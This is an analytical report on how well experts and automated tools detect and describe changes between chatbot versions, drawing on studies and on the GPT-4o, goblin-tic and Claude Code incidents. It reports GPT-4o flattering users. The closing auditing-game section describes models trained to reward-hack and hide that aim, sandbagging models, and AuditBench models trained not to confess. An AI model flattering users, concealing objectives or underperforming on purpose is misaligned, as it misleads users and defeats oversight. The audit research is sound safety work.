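The voting site for GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced no official tally. According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of the users who posted their results preferred GPT-5, but people who post results may not be typical of those who vote. Surge AI's evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% tied. The company calls this a clear preference, but with 850 conversations, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight.

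Surge AI's ratings of specific qualities are more informative. The evaluators marked GPT-4o as sycophantic, meaning too flattering or agreeable, in 9% of conversations (roughly 77) and GPT-5 in only 2% (roughly 17), a far larger difference than chance would explain. They were almost evenly divided about which model they preferred, but they still noticed a real difference between the two. This is also some of the best evidence that readers can notice a change between successive versions from one developer, although OpenAI had replaced the whole model and the evaluators knew they were comparing two different ones.

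### How well people identify a model

In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), Peng, Li and others directly tested whether people can tell two image-generating models apart. They showed each of 69 participants nine example images from each of two models, then asked them to sort ten new images by model, a task close to an ABX test. Participants were right 62.61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier averaged 99.99% on the same pairs of models.

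The classifier had trained on thousands of images, so comparing it with the participants was unfair. But even when trained on only ten images per model, it told four models apart with about 61% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants probably missed differences that were present even in a small set of examples.

As a hint, Peng and colleagues asked 61 new participants to compare style, texture and background, and average accuracy rose to 71.64%. This is encouraging for expert comparison, because experts should already know where to look. It also means a briefing can change someone's performance, so organisers should record exactly what they told the expert. Accuracy should also improve when people judge several outputs together. If mistakes on different images were independent, someone who was right 62.61% of the time on single images could identify the model behind a set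 of eleven about 81% of the time by taking the majority of eleven separate judgements.

Text seems to be about as difficult. Sun and his co-authors tried to tell two language models apart themselves and were right only 60% to 70% of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, though they knew the subject better than almost anyone. In both cases the models came from different developers, and most pairs of successive checkpoints should be more alike.

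Some people do far better when the choice is between a human author and an AI model. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to judge articles, half of them written by journalists and half by AI. The four who rarely or never used chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. The other five, who often used chatbots for writing and editing, judged the same articles and caught 93% of the AI texts, while wrongly flagging about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of the study's 300 articles.

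Like sham pairs, the human-written articles showed how often each reader raised a false alarm. Readers' confidence would have been a poor substitute for this measure, because inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, not far below the experienced readers' 4.39.

Other studies suggest that such skill is uncommon. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news articles and could not reliably tell human writing from AI writing. People who said they had relevant expertise did better, but self-reported expertise explained only about an eighth of the variation in accuracy (a correlation of 0.35). In the GPT-5 experiments in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), frequent chatbot users were better at one of two tasks and no better at the other. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which ran a Finnish version of the Turing test,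 judges relied most on the strategies that worked worst, and judging by language use lowered their accuracy to below chance.

Telling human writing from a model's is much easier than telling one checkpoint's writing from the next. Readers have a lifetime's experience of human writing, and the five experts in Russell and colleagues' study had also spent a lot of time with ChatGPT, but nobody has that kind of experience with a checkpoint that is a few hours old.

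OpenAI released o1-Pro during the study, so the researchers added articles written by it. Four of the five experts still caught at least 90% of them. The fifth had caught at least 87% of the AI articles in every earlier round but caught only 5 of the 30 by o1-Pro. This expert treated signs of informality as evidence of a human author, and o1-Pro's articles contained such signs. An expert's skill can depend on traits of particular models' writing, and an update can remove those traits without warning. A developer should therefore repeat its screening test at each release, even for experts who have passed before.

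### What classifiers can tell apart

Classifier accuracy gives a rough idea of how much difference there is for experts to find. In Sun and colleagues' best-known result, a classifier identified which of five chatbots had written a text 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Their comparisons of two sources at a time, shown in this table, are more relevant to successive versions. Guessing would be right half the time in every row.

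| What the classifier had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chatbots from two developers | 97.2% to 99.9% |
| Copies of one base model, each trained on a different model's answers | 98.9% |
| One model before and after post-training | 96.8% |
| Two sizes of one model | 63.1% to 85.5% |
| Two base models, both trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues | 59.8% |
| One model using two methods of choosing words | 50.0% to 59.6% |

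The table suggests that how easily two models can be told apart depends more on the text used in post-training than on the models they started from. Two copies of the same model became easy to tell apart after training on different answers, while models from Meta and Google became hard to tell apart after training on the same answers. An update that uses a new set of example answers may therefore be easy to detect, but one that continues an existing run for a few hundred steps may be almost impossible for a classifier to detect, and harder still for a person.

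None of these pairs is quite like two successive checkpoints of a chatbot. A model without post-training tends to continue a text rather than answer a question, so the 96.8% comes from an unusually large change. The 98.9% also probably overstates how easy it would be to tell versions apart after a routine update, because the researchers trained the two copies on answers from entirely different models.

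A classifier can also succeed by using unimportant differences. When Sun and colleagues removed the punctuation and shuffled the words in each answer, accuracy on the five chatbots fell only from 97.1% to 88.9%. Much of the evidence came from how often each model used ordinary words. Claude, for example, used even "the" and "of" less often than the others did. These differences would have no medical importance to a physician comparing the answers. A high classifier score therefore shows that two versions differ, but an expert still has to determine whether the difference matters.

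Carefully chosen questions can identify a model from very little text. *Forty Questions* (2026) collected one-word answers from 94 models and built a profile of each. In a blinded check, it queried ten of the models under random code names through a different hosting service. It identified all ten using all of its questions, and eight using only the best twenty. A developer could use the same approach to check quickly whether a model had changed, but a list of one-word answers would tell an expert almost nothing about how it had changed.

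Researchers with enough computing power could use the K2 Team's published checkpoints to find out how far apart two checkpoints must be before a reader notices a difference. They could give experts ABX tests on pairs that are progressively closer together in training, add a separate same–different test that includes sham pairs, and run a classifier on the same answers. If the classifier did well on pairs where the experts were guessing, the experts would be missing differences that are present in the text. If both were guessing, an expert who described a change between those checkpoints from the same kind of answers would have little basis for it.

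## Releases in which people sensed a change and the cause was found later

When a company updates a product, its staff may not know everything that has changed, whereas the organisers of a controlled test know whether the two versions differ. Users may know only that the product feels different. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have published accounts of several changes that people noticed before anyone could explain them.

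### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had not intended any of this, and began withdrawing the version on 28 April.

OpenAI said the update had gone through four kinds of review. Offline evaluations used fixed datasets to test mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. In-house experts gave the model a "vibe check". Safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked their ratings, preferences and usage.

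The offline results generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. None of the launch checks measured sycophancy either, so the testers had no figures to support their unease. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well.

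On this account, the testers noticed the change but didn't describe it correctly. "Tone and style" was partly accurate, since flattery does change the tone of an answer, but it made the problem sound like a matter of taste. After the release, a user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. If a tester had written "it praises bad ideas", OpenAI could have checked that the same afternoon by giving both versions fifty bad business plans and counting how many each endorsed.

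The A/B results were also weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people rate highly, so high ratings were likely whether or not the answers were good for users, a problem that the testers' impressions did not have.

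The cereal story comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Its account is more favorable to the testers. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had told the company that the new version felt off. The version was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, the testers noticed the change and identified it as sycophancy, but the company gave their judgment too little weight.

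The two accounts could both be true, because staff can discuss a problem among themselves without entering it in a formal review. OpenAI published its version four days after the rollback began. The employees' account appeared months later, when it was widely known what had gone wrong, and hindsight can make people remember a vague worry as a correct prediction. Dated messages from the channel would show what the testers wrote before the launch.

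The rollback didn't fully solve the problem because it restored a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering. A tester who compares each version only with its predecessor may find every change tolerable even when the changes add up to a large one. Also comparing each candidate with a version from six months earlier would make the cumulative change easier to see.

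OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight in its decisions, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before its release.

Whether it makes sense to block launches on testers' unease depends on how often they felt the same way about updates that turned out to be fine, which OpenAI doesn't report. Even a complete record for GPT-4o would be weak evidence, because there had been only five major updates. Suppose the testers had worried about the April update and none of the other four. If those four were all good, testers who worry about half of all good updates would still have a one in sixteen chance of worrying about none of them. The March version was apparently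 not good, so the record of good updates would be even shorter.

Instead of blocking an update, OpenAI could hold it for a day or two while the uneasy testers collect examples and someone else counts how often each version shows the behavior they dislike. A false alarm would then cause only a short delay.

### The goblin habit

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its answers and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

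This step needed a human reader, because nobody would have thought to track the word "goblin" in advance. It also needed the count, because a few sightings can't show that a word has become more common. OpenAI doesn't give the rates, but suppose the word went from appearing in 4 answers in 10,000 to 11. Someone who read 100 answers from each version would have about an 86% chance of never seeing the word. OpenAI's employees together see far more answers than that, and "goblin" is odd enough to remember, but they probably would have missed a similar rise in "however".

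The numbers did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when employees and users noticed a much bigger increase. A second analysis found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which came with instructions to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

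(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

An expert who tested only the default personality would have seen very little of this. But a third of the mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality, so its playful instructions could not fully explain them.

OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. A model may write many answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, so the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help compare answers that mentioned the creatures with answers that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned them.

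If creatures had no effect on the reward, outputs with creatures should score higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI does not say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with creatures scoring higher in 16. With 21 datasets, chance alone would produce 16 or more about one time in 75. The researchers noticed this reward because it stood out from the others, which makes a fluke more likely. But they already had a separate reason to suspect it because of the Nerdy setting.

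OpenAI still had to explain why the model mentioned goblins without the Nerdy instructions. When it tracked these mentions during training, it found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. A habit rewarded in one setting had apparently spread to others. OpenAI had also used some of the model's own answers as examples for later training, which could reinforce the habit. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI found on further investigation that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics too. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, which OpenAI could not have established from a word count alone.

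After people first noticed the goblins, nearly every step of the investigation depended on records that outsiders don't have: conversations sorted by personality setting, answers written during training, and the scores each reward gave those answers. An outside expert might have discovered that the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins unusually often, but could not have found the reward responsible.

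OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. The checkpoint still had the habit, but anyone who saw fewer goblins in Codex after that could easily have concluded that OpenAI had trained it away.

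### Complaints about Claude

In August and early September 2025, some Claude users thought its answers had got worse. A post on a personal blog, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), lists "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions". In the status notices *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic attributed the decline to bugs and denied ever lowering quality on purpose. One bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3. According to Willison (2025), the company had already reported that bugs in its serving software, which runs the models and returns their answers, affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

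When a bug affects only a few requests, users can disagree about whether anything has changed even if they all report their experience accurately. If the bug spoils 1% of answers at random, someone who sends 200 requests a day will get about two bad answers daily, while someone who sends five will get about one every twenty days and may reasonably dismiss it as bad luck. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs.

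Complaints returned in March 2026, mostly about Claude Code, which software developers use to have Claude read, write and run code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three causes.

| Change to Claude Code | In effect in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how much Claude reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users said the tool felt less intelligent |
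| Bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Claude seemed forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic's evaluations had detected the first of these effects, showing slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company thought the trade was worthwhile, but many users disagreed. An evaluation can measure a loss correctly without showing how much users will mind it.

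The bug was much harder to find. It began only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so tests that start a new session each time would never trigger it. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

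The instruction to write less had shown no sign of harm in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from Claude's instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The original evaluations had not included a test that could detect the damage.

Some users had described the decline quite precisely. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. The analysis found that between late February and early March, Claude had gone from reading several files before making a change to editing sooner, with less context. It linked this shift to Claude thinking less. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, posting as bcherny, replied that one of the changes in question only hid the thinking from the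 screen.

Both may have been partly right. Hidden thinking is not evidence of less thinking, but Anthropic had separately lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March. The dates still don't quite fit, because a decline that began in late February would predate all three changes Anthropic later identified. In early February, Anthropic had introduced a feature that lets Claude decide how much to reason about each task, but the company's post-mortem doesn't name it as a cause. Laurenzo's description of what Claude did could be accurate even if her explanation was wrong.

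Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained about two weeks of sloppy work, ignored instructions and repeated mistakes, even with Claude set to maximum effort. The lower default effort setting can't explain this, because choosing the maximum overrides it. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning is a much better explanation, and it was probably active for much of those two weeks. Anthropic's public explanation at the time centred on the default setting, so reports from people who had already changed it were a clue that something else was wrong.

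Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had deliberately weakened Claude. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that this suspicion survived the company's explanation and that some users felt "gaslit" by its earlier replies. Anthropic denied intentionally degrading its models. All three changes came from attempts to reduce waiting times or the amount of text Claude processed, so users who thought the company was economising were partly right. The company's findings did not support the idea that it had secretly substituted a weaker model.

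It is also unclear how much worse Claude Code became. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. Anthropic's 3% figure covers a single instruction on a single evaluation, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but neither measures how much worse the product became for a typical user.

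### Why outputs can't identify the cause

Write θ for a model's parameters and *s* for the system around them, down to the serving software and hardware. Given a prompt *x*, the system produces an answer *y* with probability

P(*y* | *x*, θ, *s*).

An expert who reads answers sees only samples of *y*. If a change to θ and a change to *s* would produce nearly the same distribution of answers, reading more of them will not help the expert tell which one changed.

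Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, the same day it introduced the instruction to write less. Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, so the new model and the instruction had opposite effects on length. A developer who compared Claude Code on 15 and 17 April saw only the combined result, and if the code got worse, the new model was the obvious explanation. But when Anthropic tested the instruction on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, it found the 3% drop in both, which is good evidence that the instruction caused it.

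The table uses invented scores to show how testing all four combinations separates the two effects.

| Tasks completed (invented scores) | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 77% |
| New model | 84% | 81% |

If a new model adds four points and its new instructions take away three, a user who moves from the old product to the new one sees a rise from 80% to 81% and might reasonably think that little has changed. Real effects may not simply add up. Anthropic found that its instruction did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing that line alone might not have revealed the problem.

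Outsiders can sometimes run part of this test by sending a task to the model directly through an API, without a product such as Claude Code in between. The April faults did not affect Anthropic's API, so if a task went well there and badly in Claude Code, with the same model and settings, Claude Code was the likely cause. This comparison would have been much less useful in September 2025, when the bugs affected both the API and Claude Code.

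An expert who compares "the same model" in March and May can't assume that the system around it stayed the same, even if the model's name includes a date. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) repeatedly sent one prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months. With each answer, OpenAI returned a code meant to identify the configuration that had produced it. Across 69,600 requests, they received between 37 and 223 different codes for each name, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers under its name. Four of the names included a date, which users generally take to mean that the version is fixed. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained exactly what the codes mean, and many of the differences may not affect the answers.

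Automated tests can detect much smaller changes than readers can, but they may not identify the cause. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that can detect a single step of further training from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned those probabilities.

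Tests that use only a model's answers can miss changes. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), three such tests failed to reliably distinguish two models from copies whose parameters were stored at a lower, 8-bit precision. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists this kind of compression alongside further training, new system prompts and distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. A test that compares outputs may detect any of these, but a positive result doesn't show which one occurred.

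### Delay, and the cases nobody publishes

The GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT's users within two days, and a single conversation could reveal the problem. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The first Claude bug of 2025 affected a small percentage of requests and lasted 30 days. In 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Each fault affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. The lower reasoning setting explained some of the complaints, which may also have made it harder to notice that others had different causes.

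The goblin habit took about four months to trace, partly because it seemed harmless. As a result of the delay, the next model had it too.

Complaints about OpenAI's Codex grew after the company launched a new model for it on 15 September 2025, although employees' own use and the main product statistics showed no immediate sign of trouble. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team spent a week proposing explanations and testing them one by one. The team found no single large fault, but some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex also became less accurate when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more, and more sessions were doing this. Users were connecting more tools to Codex, so some of the decline may have come from their own setups. Rising expectations, which Chen and colleagues found among people voting on chatbot answers, could have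 contributed too.

The team traced one complaint, that Codex switched languages in the middle of a sentence, to a bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of tokens. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but users could describe the symptom exactly, which gave the engineers much more information than a report that Codex had got worse.

According to johnzfitch in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the week's search also missed a bug that shipped on 1 October and was still there when the team published its findings on 31 October. The developer reported the cause in January 2026, with benchmarks and a way to reproduce it. That bug can't explain complaints from September, but a failed search is weak evidence that users imagined a change.

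The Codex investigation is unusual because OpenAI published it without finding a major fault. Companies seldom publish a post-mortem when an update worried testers but worked well, which makes testers' instincts look more reliable than they are. Companies also have little reason to publicise a problem that a tester caught before release, which makes those instincts look less useful. Faults that nobody noticed are missing from the record too. These omissions don't necessarily cancel out, and the published cases can't show which has the largest effect.

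A developer could collect better evidence by having testers record their impressions before every launch, with a date and a level of confidence, and then following up on all of them. Blocked updates never reach users, so their experience can't confirm or refute the tester's worry. The developer could still generate new answers from those versions and count how often the behaviour the tester described occurs, provided the description was specific enough to check.

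## Testing whether a description of the change is correct

A tester who reads answers from two versions of a chatbot and calls the new one "colder" could mean that it offers less sympathy, skips the greeting or refuses more requests. Colleagues might all agree but mean different things. To test the description, someone has to restate it as a claim that new answers could contradict.

### From a remark to a count

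A testable claim specifies a behaviour and the direction in which it changed, such as "when users mention a personal problem, the newer version shows less sympathy". To test it, the organisers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each version, that the tester has never seen. A second reader sees each pair in random order, without labels, and says which answer shows less sympathy, or that there is no difference. The organisers look up which version produced each answer only after the reader has judged them.

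Suppose that out of *n* pairs, the reader's choice fits the claim in *r* and contradicts it in *w*. In the remaining pairs, the reader sees no difference. The two measures that Kempf and colleagues use are then

frequency = (*r* + *w*)/*n*

accuracy = *r*/(*r* + *w*).

If the reader of 200 pairs finds the newer version less sympathetic in 60, the older version less sympathetic in 20, and no difference in 120, the frequency is 80/200, or 40%, and the accuracy is 60/80, or 75%. If the two versions were equally sympathetic, the accuracy would be about 50%. An accuracy near zero would mean the tester had found a real difference but attributed it to the wrong version.

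The counts matter as well as the percentages. If the versions were equally sympathetic, a split of 60 to 20 or better in the claim's favour would occur less than once in 100,000 tests. A split of 6 to 2 also gives 75% accuracy, but a split at least that good would occur by chance about once in seven tests.

Kempf and colleagues show that combining the two measures into one score, (*r* − *w*)/*n*, where *r* is the number of pairs the description gets right, *w* the number it gets wrong and *n* the total, can hide the difference between a dependable sign of something rare and a description that is barely better than chance. In 500 pairs, a description that applies to 10% of them and is always right will be right 50 times and never wrong. Another that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time will be right 275 times and wrong 225 times, so both score 0.1.

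When an expert lists many differences, some false claims may pass the test by luck. If the two versions are identical and the organisers test twenty claims, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, one false claim will pass on average. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* with a standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each claim, they calculate a p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least as strong. They rank the claims from the smallest p-value to the largest, find the last one whose p-value is no more than 0.05 × rank ÷ number of claims, and accept that claim and all those ranked before it. If only one of twenty claims has a low p-value, that p-value must be 0.0025 or less for the claim to be accepted.

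A claim should also cover only one difference, so an expert's remark with three parts needs three separate counts. The claim that the new answers are "colder, shorter and more formal" could pass only because they are shorter. Pope and colleagues warn that their own confirmed descriptions often combine several differences, and that a description can pass the test without every clause being correct.

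### How the approach developed

Researchers first developed this kind of test for collections of text in general. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 five texts from each of two collections and had it complete a sentence about how the two groups differed. They repeated this with different samples to get 60 candidate descriptions. A second model then checked each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, and the researchers kept the best five.

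They tried this on 54 pairs of collections for which people had already written descriptions. A small version of GPT-3, with no special training, came close to the human description in 4 of the 54 cases without the checking step and in 17 with it. Their best system, which used a larger and specially trained model, came close in 41. Much of the improvement came from discarding plausible suggestions that failed the check. This is encouraging for human experts, who could test their own first impressions in the same way.

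Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed up with *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, in which they divided each collection in half, using one half to find differences and the other to confirm them. They also built 300 test problems with known answers, each containing a more obvious difference as a distraction. For instance, one collection might be mostly about sport and the other mostly about art, with the distraction that the first was in English and the second in French. Telling the system what kind of difference to look for made it correct 12% more often. An update can create the same difficulty if it changes both the layout of a chatbot's answers, which is easy to see, and the quality of its advice.

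Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, applied the idea to pairs of language models. In their system, one model reads a few answers from each side and proposes traits, such as "formal" or "friendly". Two other models then judge which answer in each new pair shows more of the trait. They see every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, so that the order of the answers doesn't determine the result.

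Dunlap and colleagues tested whether VibeCheck finds the same differences people do by running it on answers written by humans and by ChatGPT. In an earlier study, 200 people had each looked at between 100 and 200 examples of these answers, which produced a list of ten differences. VibeCheck found most of them, including ChatGPT's formality, length and lack of emotion. It missed that ChatGPT may make up facts, and that ChatGPT sticks closely to the question while people wander off it. Recognising an invented fact, unlike recognising formality, requires knowing the subject, which is one of the better arguments for using domain experts.

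VibeCheck also shows why the combined score is risky. It uses essentially that score to measure how well a trait separates two models, and it discards any trait that scores below 0.05. In the later study by Kempf and colleagues, the most important finding in the comparison was the description "gives harmful advice". It was right whenever it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of pairs, so it would score 0.034 and be discarded.

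### Two planted changes and one ordinary release

Kempf and colleagues compared two automated describers, neither of which involved a human expert. Both based their descriptions on answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers scored the descriptions on answers to 500 other prompts.

The first describer used a language model to list the differences in each pair of answers. Software then grouped similar remarks, dropped any group in which fewer than 65% of the remarks pointed to the same version, and had the model summarise each remaining group in a sentence. The second describer fed all the answers to a separate model and used a sparse autoencoder to split that model's activations into recognisable features. It then found the features that appeared more often in one version's answers. Because the activations came from the separate model, not the versions under comparison, this evidence was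 behavioural too. The first describer's language model also judged the held-out pairs, without knowing which version each description was supposed to fit.

For the planted changes, the researchers used a Qwen model further trained on risky financial advice and a Gemma model trained to respond as if its user were a woman. They compared each with the model it came from. They also compared the stable and preview releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, though nobody outside Google knew how those two actually differed. The table gives some of the first describer's results.

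| Versions compared | Description | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before and after extra training | Trained version gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |
| Qwen, before and after extra training | Trained version gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Gemma, before and after extra training | Trained version gives much shorter answers | 83.0% | 97.3% |
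| Gemma, before and after extra training | Trained version confidently states things that are false | 26.5% | 72.0% |
| Gemini, stable and preview | Preview uses tables | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini, stable and preview | Preview uses headings and distinct sections | 87.4% | 70.0% |

Both describers found the risky advice. The first description's perfect accuracy is based on about 17 pairs, which is enough to show that the trained version was more harmful, but the true accuracy could be as low as about 84%. The second describer used broader wording: advice that was counter-intuitive, potentially harmful or contrary to common practice, often in an overconfident tone. For the same model and prompts, that description had an accuracy of 96.5% and a frequency of 17.2%, five times the first description's 3.4%. Frequency therefore depends heavily on wording, and 3.4% can't be taken as the rate at which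 the model does harm.

The most obvious change to the Qwen model was in the length of its answers, which fell from an average of 496 tokens to 68. An expert who reported only that the answers were much shorter would have been right about most pairs but would have missed the danger.

Neither describer found the Gemma model's assumption that its user was female, which hardly ever showed in the answers they read. The researchers confirmed the assumption by asking questions such as what to wear to a wedding. They then found 57 prompts among their original 1,000 that might reveal it and generated 200 answers to each from both versions. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the versions. They got the same result with the 513 most suitable prompts from a larger search.

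The changes that the describers did report in the Gemma model were often real. Its answers had become shorter and more repetitive, apparently as side effects of the extra training. Organisers who test human experts with planted changes should expect similar side effects. If their answer key lists only the planted change, they will score correct observations as false alarms, so they need to count how often an unexpected claim holds on new pairs before rejecting it.

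For Gemini, the researchers confirmed the rise in tables by counting them. They also found that the share of answers containing equations in LaTeX, a typesetting format, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. But the describers' claims about Gemini were only 63.4% accurate on average with the first method and 72.3% with the second, compared with more than 87% for both methods on the planted changes. Ordinary releases seem considerably harder to describe, so an expert's success on planted changes probably overstates how well they would do on ordinary releases.

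An expert's description could go through the same test, since neither formula depends on who wrote it. Like the first describer, experts could also take notes on each pair and count how many contradict their description, which tests a favourite theory more strictly than an overall impression does. Human readers might be better judges than the automated one, which treated the phrase "especially for women" as evidence of a female user in one answer and as neutral in another, although both gave almost identical advice about clothing for Morocco. People could make the same mistake, so the organisers should agree on what counts as evidence before anyone starts.

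Pope and colleagues compared a Llama model with a copy that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. For each of 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, they had a language model read about 20 pairs of answers and describe a difference. None of the 135 descriptions passed the test on new prompts. On prompts about real people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 passed, mostly because the copy gave vaguer or less accurate completions. A describer that has to name a difference will name one even when there is little to find, and a person paid to find differences probably will too.

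Their method also found unintended changes. After the researchers edited ten facts in another Llama model, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model began bringing up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in answers about unrelated subjects. A standard test of yes-or-no answers showed almost no change. In 36 further tests, the researchers instructed a model to adopt a persona, and the method identified the persona every time. But such an instruction changes a model much more obviously than most updates do.

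### How people do when the answer is known

In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 50 people a small version of the expert's task and kept the answers of 47. Participants saw two groups of ten texts, each text about 30 words long, and described any differences between the groups. The researchers told them there could be none, one or several. In one task, the texts described a doctor, and the real difference was the doctor's gender. In the other, they described a harvest, and one group mentioned corn where the other mentioned beans and maize.

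Fewer than 60% of the participants who worked without help noticed the doctor's gender, and only 25% noticed the crops. In the harvest task, 54% reported differences that weren't systematic after reading only about 600 words. When the researchers showed participants the words that distinguished the two groups, many more found the difference.

The participants were members of the public, and the differences came from changes to the prompt, not the model. An agronomist would surely have done better with the crops, but might still have seen false patterns in twenty random texts. Counting how often each pattern appeared in new texts would have exposed most of the false ones.

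Auditing games are a harder problem, in which researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known case, which Marks and others ran in 2025. The model's objective was reward hacking, which means pursuing high scores instead of doing what the scores are supposed to measure. Its makers had also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model with a range of auditing tools, and three found the objective.

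This shows that people can identify a concealed aim, but with only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. In another game, some models were sandbagging (deliberately performing below their ability), and investigators who could use only the models' inputs and outputs couldn't reliably tell which ones. Games with human investigators are also hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't play again.

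AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3, one for each combination of 14 behaviours and four training recipes. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

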